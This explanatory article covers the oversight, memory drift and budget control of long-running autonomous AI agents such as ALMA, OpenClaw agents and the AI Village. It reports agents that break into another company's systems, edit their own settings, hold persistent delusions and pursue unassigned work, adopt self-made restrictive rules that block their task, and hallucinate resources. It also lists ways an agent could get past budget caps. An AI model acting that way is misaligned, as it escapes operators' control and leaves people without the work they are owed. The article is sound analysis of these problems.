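# Long-running autonomous AI agents with budgets and public accounts: oversight, logging and accountability

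## What a long-running autonomous agent is and who stands behind it

A long-running autonomous agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop for days or months, choosing and carrying out actions without a person prompting each one. Since 2025, hobbyists, non-profits and companies have given such agents email, social media and code-hosting accounts, usually with a limited budget. The operator is whoever starts the agent, pays for it and holds its accounts. Other people mostly encounter the agent through an account that writes to them or posts about them, and they often cannot tell who the operator is or whether anyone is monitoring it.

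ALMA is a small example, set up by a developer in Germany who works in the business-software language ABAP. The developer connected Anthropic's model Claude to OpenClaw, a free program that runs language models as agents, and gave ALMA $100 in cryptocurrency, a Twitter account, an email address and command-line access, but no task. ALMA runs around the clock in 24 sessions a day. Four use Claude Opus for what the developer calls strategic thinking, and the other twenty use the smaller Claude Sonnet for daily operations. The logs are on a public website.

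This account of ALMA's first five days comes from its developer. ALMA wrote essays and contacted other agents on Twitter. It read an essay in which another developer, Jeff Geerling, argues that AI is destroying open-source software and mentions OpenClaw by name, and it wrote a reply conceding that it was an example of what he was warning about. It then looked into ways of donating cryptocurrency and sent about $40, two-fifths of its money, to a children's hospital in Uganda. The developer highlights that ALMA nearly donated at midnight just to prove it could but, without being told to, waited until morning and did some research first.

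Outsiders can confirm some of this, because cryptocurrency payments and tweets leave public records. But they have only the developer's word that nobody prompted the midnight decision and that the developer never interacts with ALMA directly. The logs are weaker evidence than they could be, because ALMA writes them itself and decides what to publish. The phrase "no instructions" also needs some qualification, since the developer chose the schedule, models, tools and budget, all of which shape what the agent is likely to do.

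### The parts of a deployment

Nous Research, an AI company that built a self-running Twitter account, divides such a system into a foundation model, an event loop, a memory and the accounts that serve as tools. It notes that the developer can usually control all of these. A fuller list would add the timer, the credentials and the budget.

A language model computes only when it receives input, so a long-running agent needs a timer to prompt it. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) quotes Fabian Stelzer, the founder of a platform for building agents, who says that models are "kind of dead" between prompts. OpenClaw's timer, called the heartbeat, prompts the agent at set intervals to look for something to do. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and the operator can change it.

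The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, in ALMA's case OpenClaw. At each heartbeat, it builds a prompt, sends it to the model, and executes whatever action the model's reply calls for. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold also stores the memory, in files that earlier sessions leave for later ones. ALMA's change of plan could last from midnight to morning only because it was saved in such a file. Another file, the identity file, describes who the agent is and how it should behave, and some operators let the agent rewrite it. According to SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, allowed this for Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that he set to make itself a millionaire.

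Tools are the actions that the scaffold can execute for the model, such as running a command, sending an email or posting a tweet. Most of them need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that an outside service uses to recognise an account. The service checks the credential but cannot check who is using it, so an operator or a thief with a copy can act as the agent. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still stores credentials unencrypted on disk.

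The budget includes both the cost of model calls, which the model provider charges to the operator, and the money the agent itself can spend, like ALMA's $100. When that money is in a cryptocurrency wallet, a mistaken payment can't be reversed. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that Lobstar Wilde sent all its memecoins (joke currencies built around internet trends), worth $441,000, to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. The entry's summary is labelled as written by an AI.

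### The parties and what each can see

Four parties matter besides the operator. The model provider is the company that serves the model, which may not be the company that trained it. For example, Meta trained the Llama models, but other firms sell access to them. The host owns the computer that runs the scaffold. People can install OpenClaw on their own machines (Binns, 2026), which makes the operator the host too, though others rent a server. Platforms are the services where the agent has its accounts. The fourth party is the people the agent reaches, many of whom never contacted it.

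| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prompts, replies, actions, memory files and accounts | Little, but only if the operator looks |
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, with the time, the session and the customer account | The tools, the machine and what the agent did in the outside world |
| Host | The running machine, which it can also switch off | The inside of a sealed hardware enclave, if the operator uses one |
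| Platform | The agent's account, its posts and its network traffic | Which model, provider and session produced a post |
| People reached | The message and the account that sent it | The operator, the provider, and whether a person wrote or approved the message |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the central difficulty an observability gap. Someone investigating a complaint can watch the agent and even talk to it, but cannot see the model calls or the account that pays for them. The provider logs both but does not know what the calls led to. A complaint about a harassing message contains nothing that would identify the right session among the many running at the same time. People were in roughly this position with MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator they could not identify from its posts.

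The gap can arise even between two technically expert companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity inside its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was responsible, and this became clear only when the two investigations met. OpenAI was both operator and model provider, so one company held everything in the top two rows of the table.

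Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons, and that investigators with legal powers can trace an agent in a single case by combining platform records, payment records and server logs. They worry about the volume of cases, since each one takes a separate investigation across several organisations. Their own method also requires a provider that keeps a log, and there is no such provider if the operator runs the model on private hardware.

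Operators can also be unaware of what their agents are doing, mostly for reasons within their control. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said in February 2026 that he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had not explicitly told it to do this, and he did not think the profile portrayed him accurately. He could presumably have found out earlier from information on his own machine.

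Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agent itself acted. Nous Research points out that a developer who holds the password can post as the agent, or delete its posts, without anyone detecting it. Nobody can check a developer's promise to forget the password, either. To get round this, people from Nous Research and the Teleport/Flashbots team built TEE_HEE, an agent with a Twitter account and an Ethereum wallet. They ran it inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. Software inside this environment set new passwords for the email and Twitter accounts, deleted any linked phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session. The hardware then signed a certificate containing a fingerprint of the running software, which outsiders could compare with the published code.

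That is much better evidence than ALMA's developer can offer, but it is incomplete. The model ran elsewhere, and Nous Research says it relied on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to models, to carry out the calls faithfully. To prove that nobody was interfering with the agent, its makers also had to give up most of their ability to correct it. The enclave released the passwords to them after seven days, and until then they could intervene only by switching the machine off.

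### Who runs such agents

ALMA's developer is a private experimenter, one person acting out of curiosity with money he or she can afford to lose. Pash is also a private experimenter, although SolanaFloor reports that he gave Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana, 500 times ALMA's budget. No institution stands behind these operators. ALMA runs day and night, and the only person responsible for it deliberately avoids intervening.

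Research non-profits run agents to learn, and show others, how models behave over long periods. The AI Village, which keeps a group of agents running in public view, is the best-known case. Companies have more varied reasons. TEE_HEE demonstrated a technique, while OpenAI was testing what its own models could do. A company that develops its own models can also search the provider's logs as well as the operator's, which a hobbyist or non-profit cannot do.

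All of these operators published something about what they were doing, either by choice or because an incident forced them to, and this skews the record. Chocron and colleagues also count operators who use agents for scams, harassment or break-ins, and who do not publish their logs. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, expects cybercriminals to be the first to force the wider public to deal with agents.

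### From Mark V. Shaney to OpenClaw

Programs have posted under invented names for over forty years. In the early 1980s Rob Pike, a programmer at Bell Labs, wrote messages by hand for made-up characters on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, but found it too much work. He then designed a program called Mark V. Shaney to do it instead, with code by Bruce Ellis and Don P. Mitchell. By 1984 its messages were appearing in a group for single people. The name is a pun on "Markov chain", the statistical method the program used.

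As usually described, the program lists every run of three consecutive words in a sample of text. It starts from two words, randomly picks a word that follows that pair in the list, and repeats the step with the newest two words. A continuation that occurs twice as often in the sample is twice as likely to be picked. The real program may have been more refined. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) doubts the usual description because language models of the period used better statistical estimates. Many readers took Shaney for a person. Others asked whether it was a secret AI experiment, and some demanded that somebody shut it down, without knowing who ran it. Shaney had no tools, money or choice of actions, so it was not an agent in the present sense, but its readers were already asking who was behind it. Language Log adds, with some irony, that in December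 2025 the AI Village made Pike himself very angry.

Truth Terminal, which first posted to X on 17 June 2024, had money as well as a public account. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model further on his conversations with Claude Opus. Within weeks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Ayrey says that before sending the money, Andreessen asked him privately whether the bot was truly autonomous.

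Truth Terminal was only partly autonomous. It read its feed and generated replies, but Walker reports that it could not tweet without Ayrey's input. Ayrey describes steering it away from anything truly horrible by asking for more candidates, and otherwise choosing the reply that best represented what the model intended. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he also speaks of selecting branches of the output, and is unsure whether "the agent" is the model, the bot or the ideas it spreads. Accounts differ on how the tweets were posted. Nous Research describes a person copying the text across and posting it by hand, while Daily Dot reported that Ayrey had the log-in details but said he did not post and had deleted only two posts. This difference matters less because a person who chooses among several possible tweets has a large say in what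 appears, even if they don't post it themselves.

On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to Truth Terminal with a link to a new memecoin, $GOAT. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, found that it did in nearly every branch, and approved its tweet. A month later the coin's total market value passed $1 billion. Traders sent large gifts of it to Ayrey and the bot, whose holdings Walker puts at about $50 million at their peak in one passage and at over $66 million in another. Ayrey, who had begun alone with an art project, hired a team and, in early 2025, set up the Truth Collective, which is to become a non-profit and own the wallets.

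OpenClaw removed the need for someone like Ayrey at the keyboard. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as what he called a weekend project, and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and through them to a user's email, calendar and files. It is open source, so anyone can copy and change it. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so users need no special hardware and can rent the strongest models available. Chocron and colleagues give this as the main reason operators prefer hosted models, particularly for long-horizon planning and tool use.

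According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw spread within days of a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January, and for a time it drew more Google searches than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. By 2 March, about 247,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had bookmarked it. ALMA and Lobstar Wilde both run on it. People who wanted an agent with a timer, a memory and a set of accounts no longer had to write the software or even understand it well. This alarmed one of OpenClaw's maintainers, who warned that anyone who could not use a command line should not use the program.

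## How an agent keeps running for weeks

A scaffold keeps an agent running by repeating a short cycle of prompt and action. The best-documented example is the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, and the agents share a group chat where Sage sets them a goal, usually a new one every Monday. Binksmith, who directs Sage, describes the system in *How the AI Village works*. This is the operator's own account, but researchers can check it against more than a year of transcripts that Sage has released.

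### One cycle of the loop

A cycle begins when the Village's server puts together a prompt. The prompt starts with text that Sage wrote about the agent's situation, tools and current goal. The agent's memory, a long note it has written to itself, comes next. The rest consists of new messages in the group chat, the agent's latest actions, and the reasoning it produced while taking them.

The model replies in a set format that names a tool and how to use it, such as clicking at particular coordinates, typing some text or sending a chat message. The server carries out the action on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt. The model can't check whether its click landed on the right button until it gets that screenshot. It then picks another action, and the cycle repeats for as long as the server is running. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so Sage gives it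 a command line instead, and it sometimes asks other agents to do things that need a mouse.

The Village has run for well over a year, but not around the clock. In June 2026 it was live for four hours each weekday, and by early July it was live for eight, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The agents keep their memory between sessions, so on Monday they can resume where they stopped on Friday. Sage mostly leaves them alone. Binksmith says it typically sends one message to start each goal and one to four more during the week.

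### Memory and what it loses

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few hours of screenshots and messages would fill it. After every 40 actions, the scaffold therefore encourages the agent to use a tool called "consolidate". The agent is then prompted to write down everything it wants to remember from the current session. The server adds this note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the updated memory but not the events behind it. AI Digest, the website where Sage publishes the Village, has a page about one of the agents, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which lists an average of 176 computer actions an hour. That works out to about one consolidation every 14 minutes. By November 2026 this agent had been through 10,281 computer sessions.

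The notes would eventually fill the context window too, so when the memory passes a certain length, Sage has the agent shorten it. Sage encourages the agent to keep as much as it can and sets a minimum length. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent may rewrite the same passage many times. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have about a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. Real agents keep whatever looks useful at the time rather than dropping facts at random, but what looks useful during a chess tournament may be quite different from what they need a month later.

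Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. The account still exists, and people can still write to it. Sage provides a search tool for such cases. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the full chat transcript from that period and answers. But the agent has to realise that something is missing before it can ask. It may also happen to get a reminder from another agent or find one in its own project files.

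Rewriting can also strip a claim of its evidence. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out that within a session an agent can check its action log to see whether something happened. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the agent accepts it as given in later sessions. Some agents also fill gaps with plausible inventions, which look the same as true entries once they are in memory. For example, AI Village's review of 2025 says that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated resources such as a phone and a budget.

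More storage does not necessarily help an agent remember. Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document events, conversations and its reflections on memory. Its operators reported in an AI Village post that many of the memories were distorted or missing.

### Heartbeats, scheduled jobs and identity files

The Village's server prompts an agent again as soon as the last action is done. An OpenClaw agent works in bursts, each started by its heartbeat or a scheduled job. A scheduled job runs at a set time and has its own instruction, such as summarising the inbox every morning. Both triggers let an agent act when nobody has written to it. Bau Lab (2026), a university research group that ran six agents on OpenClaw, says they could contact people, make plans and act across sessions without a person approving each action.

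Between these bursts the agent exists only as files. One of them is the identity file, which OpenClaw calls *SOUL.md*. Its default text says to the model: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." It also says that the model is "becoming someone", and that it should keep private things private, be careful with emails, tweets and anything else public, and ask before acting externally if in doubt. The agent may update the file as it learns who it is, but should tell the user if it does.

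The same file therefore contains both the rules and the permission to change them. That permission would let an agent remove the line about asking first, and also the line that asks it to tell the user. Lobstar Wilde's operator deliberately let it edit its identity file, and MJ Rathbun also ran from an identity file. People who install OpenClaw and never open the default file have given the same permission, perhaps without knowing it.

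### What agents do without a task

A heartbeat often wakes an agent that has nothing in particular to do, and ALMA never had a task at all. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied this situation by running six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. He told each model in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Its final response in each cycle became a private note to itself in the next. It could store and search memories and message the operator, who mostly just replied, but it could not run code or do anything in the outside world.

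Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent devised a variation on a search algorithm that imitates ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reading the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote at length about philosophical questions of identity, memory and consciousness. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophical, while Grok 4 produced one run of each pattern. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its run.

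The consistency is striking, but Szeider ran each model only three times. He also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.2 or below for all six. Runs of the same model would tend to be similar at that setting, although Grok's were not. The prompt probably influenced the results too. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, which comes close to inviting it to write about itself. The operator also told one agent that the point was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom, and he challenged another's reasoning.

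Szeider names the ten cycles and the lack of outside actions as limits. Both matter a great deal here, because ten cycles is less than half a day of ALMA's schedule, and an agent with no email account cannot send anyone unwanted email. All six models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. The study does support the claims that an agent can stay active without a task and that the choice of model can strongly affect what it does. An operator who switches models halfway through may therefore get a rather different agent with the same name and accounts.

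### How behaviour changes while the model stays the same

A second part of Szeider's study changed the agent's history instead. After the tenth cycle, he gave each of the six models the history of every run and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (full human-level sapience). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 when it continued its own runs, but an average of 9.3 when it continued those of Claude Sonnet 4. The model and the question were the same in both cases, and only the history differed. Szeider does not treat the ratings as evidence of consciousness, and what a model writes about itself may differ from what it does.

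The same mechanism can work slowly in a long-running agent. A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and on its prompt. The weights may stay the same for months, but the prompt includes memory that the model wrote in earlier sessions, so each session's output becomes part of the next session's input. An agent that receives one complaint might note that people dislike unexpected emails. In a later session, it could shorten this to a rule against emailing people, and its memory would then contain the rule with no record that it came from a single complaint.

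Something similar happened in practice at AI Village. In the winter of 2025–26, Sage changed its agents' prompts to stop unsolicited outreach, and the agents now need Sage's approval to contact people. By the following summer, Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 agents, had filled its memory with its own rules against messaging or bothering anyone. These rules were stricter than anything in Sage's prompts, even though Luna's goal at the time was to contact other AI agents. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 immediately accepted a poor specification from GPT-5.5 for a model that was to lead the agents. The operators think Opus's memory had primed it to seek consensus and avoid distractions.

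Research on single conversations makes this more plausible. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 434*, reports work from Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Stanford in which models changed both their stated beliefs and their behaviour during one conversation. Such changes are lost when an ordinary conversation ends, but an agent's memory carries them forward. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats this as a separate risk and uses the term "mis-evolution" for agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

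People disagree about whether such changes tend to make agents worse. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal compares this drift to entropy. A system can match its specification in only a few ways and depart from it in many, so haphazard changes to its weights or memory should usually move it away from the specification. The post presents this only as a possibility, and the analogy is weaker for memory edits, because the agent chooses them and can use them to correct itself. Luna's rules suggest that drift need not make an agent more reckless, since Luna had moved away from its instructions by becoming too cautious to do its job.

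### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined the Village on 24 April 2025, has left the longest public record of an agent developing problems over time. In 2025 it spent days claiming that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* quotes its statement that its machine was in "a state of advanced, cascading failure". Sage repaired the computer and talked to the agent until it seemed better. In 2026 the agent wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", claiming to have proof that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system.

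AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) covers what happened next, in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a warning that it may contain errors. In the week before 22 June, Gemini 2.5 Pro documented hostile attacks 58 times and never started the computer game it was supposed to be playing. On 22 June, Sage asked the other agents to help, but at first even good news seemed to confirm Gemini 2.5 Pro's theory. When a web search for firewall tools returned ordinary results, it took this as a sign that it had slipped past the adversary's filter.

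Some of the other agents told Gemini 2.5 Pro that there was no adversary, and several urged it to run simple checks before it touched the firewall. It fetched a web page and simulated installing a program, and both worked. After nine minutes, by AI Village's count, it formally withdrew its theory of an adversary. Its memory still contained the correction a week later. It returned to the Village's goals but was no better at them than before. It mostly clicked in the wrong places, and it now blamed its failures on bugs.

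According to AI Digest's later summary, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the retraction "didn't hold for long". In November 2026 the agent twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, because it had misread a list of them. Its memory that month described it as "a writer who has transitioned into an engineering role" and presented four failed code submissions as the turning point in a story of personal transformation. Another agent had to order it several times to stop doing work that nobody had assigned to it. Each time, the first agent promised to stay inactive, then acted on a go-ahead meant for someone else.

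AI Digest has published a guest study of this agent as a natural case of "compounding misalignment". AI Village, apparently summarising that study, reports that a state of despair pushed the model into misalignment, meaning that it pursued aims its operators had not given it. "Compounding" fits the record, because each session inherited the previous one's belief in an adversary and added new evidence for it.

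This case shows that an agent's false belief can last for weeks, across hundreds of fresh sessions, and displace the goal that Sage repeated in every prompt. Other agents could talk the agent out of the belief, at least for a while. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and people studied this agent because it was so unusual. At least 14 other agents were running at the time with nearly the same scaffold and memory system, and none is known to have developed a comparable delusion. According to AI Village's review of 2025, the newer Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. So the memory system alone does not explain the delusion, and something about this particular model must have contributed.

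The causal claim about despair is harder to support. The agent was bad at using its computer, and constant failure could have produced both the despairing messages and the neglect of its goals, without one leading to the other. Other agents may also have influenced it. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, offered to write it a manifesto about its supposed vigil. The Village provides only one history, so a proper test would run several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks, some with the accumulated memory and some with an empty one.

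### The agent a month later

The instructions an operator wrote on the first day may no longer describe the agent that is running a month later. Sage repeats its own text in every prompt, so that part stays fixed even as the memory around it grows. An OpenClaw operator who keeps the default identity file cannot count on its text staying fixed. To find out what the agent is now working from, the operator has to compare the current memory and identity file with dated copies of earlier versions. Any rule that matters should be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

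Testing before launch has a related weakness, since it usually examines a model with little or no accumulated memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that work on getting a model right in training may not catch misalignment that arises well into deployment. An operator could repeat the same tests every few weeks with the agent's current files loaded, and could also recheck repairs over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correction was still in its memory after a week, so a single check then would have suggested that the problem was solved.

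## How budgets are set and enforced

A long-running agent has four budgets, although operators often talk about only one. Model usage is what the operator pays the provider to process prompts and write replies. Running time is how long the agent's computer and timer stay on. Spendable money is what the agent can pay other people, such as ALMA's $100. The fourth budget is the number of actions the agent may take, such as ten emails a day. Limiting one budget does little to limit the others.

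### Where a limit can sit

The simplest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than $5 a day". The agent will probably try to comply, but it often cannot see its own bill, and it may misremember the limit or make one up, as o3 did in the AI Village. If the limit is in an identity file that the agent can edit, the agent can also delete it.

A limit in the scaffold is firmer because ordinary software does the counting, but it fails if the agent can change that software, as an agent with command-line access to its own machine often can. *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days* (feralghost, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that edited its own settings to switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The agent didn't check that the installed version of OpenClaw supported the new model, and it was down for ten hours. The two models cost the same, but an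 agent that can edit this setting could also pick one that costs several times as much. The account is self-reported, and the agent may have written it, since "feralghost" is a name the agent chose.

A hard cap is a limit that software or an account outside the agent's control enforces. Each of the four budgets can have one.

| Budget | Where a hard cap can sit | How an agent might get round it |
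|---|---|---|
| Model usage | The provider account, or a separate machine that forwards the model calls | Raising the limit on the billing page, or calling another provider's model |
| Running time | The host, which can switch the machine off on a set date | Renting another server |
| Spendable money | A prepaid card or a separate wallet | Earning money or receiving gifts |
| Number of actions | The email service or other platform, or a tool that runs on another machine | Doing the same thing with a different tool |

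Most of these workarounds need credentials or money that the operator doesn't have to hand over. The easiest mistake is to let an agent use a browser logged in to the operator's billing page, since the agent could then raise its own limit.

### How long a budget lasts

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is slightly shorter than a word on average. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If a call has I input tokens and O output tokens, at prices of p and q dollars per million, it costs:

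c = (I × p + O × q) / 1,000,000

An agent that makes n calls an hour and has fixed costs of f dollars a day, such as a rented server, will use up a budget of B dollars in this many days:

D = B / (24 × n × c + f)

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with 40,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens therefore costs $0.095. An agent making ten such calls an hour spends $22.80 a day, so a $500 budget lasts about 22 days. A server at $15 a month would shorten this by only half a day. Anthropic also hosts agents for $0.08 per hour of running time plus the cost of tokens, and does not charge for idle time.

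Input makes up 84% of the cost in this example, so most of the money goes to rereading the agent's own instructions, memory and recent history. The choice of model affects the cost even more. The same calls would cost $1.14 a day with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and $91.20 a day with Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, $500 would last over 14 months with Haiku and less than six days with Fable. However, Haiku's prices rise fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and an agent with a long memory could pass that threshold without its operator noticing.

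Caching can make these figures much better or slightly worse. The provider stores the processed opening of a prompt for a limited time and charges less if the next prompt begins with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, $4 to store it for an hour, and $0.10 to reuse it. Each reuse restarts the storage period.

Suppose an agent makes ten evenly spaced calls an hour, and the first 35,000 tokens of each prompt stay the same. The calls are six minutes apart, so a cached copy of those tokens that lasts five minutes expires before the next call, and the operator pays to store it again every time. A copy that lasts an hour can be reused until those tokens change. If they include the agent's memory, and the agent rewrites it every hour, the provider also has to store a new copy every hour.

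The opposite problem is a growing prompt. If each call adds 2,000 tokens of results and the scaffold starts a fresh session after 40 calls, the prompt averages 79,000 tokens. If it never starts a fresh session, total spending rises roughly with the square of the number of calls. The money then runs out in just under two days, about when the prompt reaches Sonnet's limit of one million tokens.

| Sonnet 5.5, ten calls an hour | Cost per day | How long $500 lasts |
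|---|---|---|
| No caching, constant prompt | $22.80 | 22 days |
| Five-minute cache, calls six minutes apart | $27.00 | 18.5 days |
| One-hour cache, opening never changes | $6.84 | 73 days |
| One-hour cache, opening changes every hour | $10.12 | 49 days |
| No caching, prompt grows for 40 calls, then resets | $41.52 | 12 days |
| No caching, prompt never resets | Rises all the time | Under 2 days |

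The formula's accuracy therefore depends on its estimate of the average cost of a call. An operator can get a much better estimate by running the agent for a few days and dividing the bill by the number of calls. Anthropic has no published guidance on cost per task for an agent that works in the messaging program Slack, and similarly suggests that customers set a limit they are comfortable with for the first month and then adjust it.

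### What two deployments cost

The AI Village cost about $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure when it ran more than 15 agents for 20 hours a week, according to Binksmith. It has since extended its hours. With 15 agents, that comes to about $7.70 per agent per hour. If the other agents work at about the same pace as Gemini 2.5 Pro, each action costs about four cents.

The agent that feralghost describes costs about $115 a month, of which €15 pays for a server and $100 for a flat-rate Claude subscription. The agent wakes up every hour, so each awakening costs about 16 cents. The subscription price is the same however much the agent does.

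For this reason, the two totals are a poor measure of the deployments' efficiency. The Village runs several companies' most capable models and sends them screenshots all day. The hobby agent runs a single model, which its operator switched from Opus to Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 to save money. feralghost says that paying by the token would cost significantly more than the subscription. Flat-rate plans often limit usage within a five-hour or weekly window, so a busy agent runs out of allowance and has to wait for the window to reset.

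Published estimates of token use can be far too low for an agent with a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Paperclip's *Costs*, part of the documentation for a program that runs teams of agents, estimates that a busy agent might process 100,000 to 500,000 tokens a month, for about $3 to $15. The hobby agent's memory files alone take up about 8,000 tokens, so reading them once an hour uses almost 5.8 million tokens a month before the agent has done any work. *Costs* correctly notes that an agent that wakes every 15 minutes makes roughly four times as many calls as one that wakes every hour.

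### Why checking the balance can fail

Many scaffolds check before each model call whether there is money left. This works if calls happen one at a time, but they can overlap when an agent starts sub-agents or a scheduled job runs during a heartbeat. For example, if the cap is $10 and the agent has spent $9.70, five calls costing up to $0.25 each might begin at the same moment. All five pass the check because none has finished and the recorded spending is still $9.70, so the total can reach $10.95.

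Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes a reusable design that checks the remaining budget before each call and records the usage afterwards. Unless something else forces calls to run one at a time, several can pass the check before any usage is recorded and together exceed the budget. The design would still be an improvement for many operators, since Yu finds that agent frameworks often have no cost controls.

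The scaffold can prevent this by reserving the most a call could cost before sending it. In the example, the first call reserves $0.25, which brings the committed total to $9.95. The second would bring it to $10.20, so the scaffold refuses it, along with the other three. If the first call turns out to cost only $0.04, the scaffold releases the remaining $0.21, and another call can go ahead. Checking and reserving must happen as a single step, or two calls could both pass the check before either reserves its cost. Programmers usually ensure this with a lock, which lets only one process access the balance at a time.

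### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues cases in which agents spent more than people intended. Khan chose 21 GitHub projects, mostly frameworks for building agents, and searched their public issue reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Of 167 candidates from 2023 to April 2026, Khan included 110 in the catalogue and counts 63 of those as confirmed incidents. The other 47 are mostly requests for budget features or admissions by developers that such a feature was missing.

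Each project needed at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and either some kind of budget setting or an issue about overspending. Khan therefore presents the catalogue as evidence that overruns recur in many independent projects, but makes no claim about how common they are. The catalogue includes no closed commercial products and only one entry from OpenClaw. In a second search that did not select projects by budget keywords, Khan found possible cases in 12 of 20 popular projects, although only one person classified them.

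Even the figure of 63 is a little uncertain. Khan and a second rater agreed well when they sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and developers' comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the 63 come from a separate grouping, which readers cannot reproduce from any single column of the published data.

Khan divides the 110 entries into eight causes. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which the agent keeps retrying a failed step and nothing tracks the total cost of the attempts. Another 22 involve spending that users could not see or that the software reported wrongly. Growing prompts and growing stored data account for 13 each, and in 12 cases the framework lacked a budget feature. Eleven involve delegation to several sub-agents, as in the $10 example. In the remaining 12, the software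 silently dropped settings meant for the provider, or images inflated the prompt. The two raters agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.44), so the exact counts matter less than the variety of causes.

Most individual losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, which one user spent unintentionally. Another user lost $235 in four days to a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly summarise its own context. In a third case, the expense came from a component that observed the agent and sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

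Developers often fixed these bugs within days, but Khan found no case where they had prevented an overrun before somebody paid for it. This is partly because Khan drew on GitHub complaints, which people seldom file when a budget check works.

### Testing the fix

Khan also built a budget library in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. The library reserves each call's estimated maximum cost and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. A program won't compile if it copies a budget or uses one after handing it to a sub-agent.

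In the main test, three sub-agents shared a budget of 0.06 cents, and each call to Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 0.023 cents. An ordinary Python counter without a lock allowed all three calls and overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, the counter allowed one call and never overspent. The Rust library never overspent either, but it refused all three calls because it gave each sub-agent a third of the budget, which was less than the estimated maximum of 0.031 cents for one call. When Khan raised the budget to 0.1 cents, all the calls went through.

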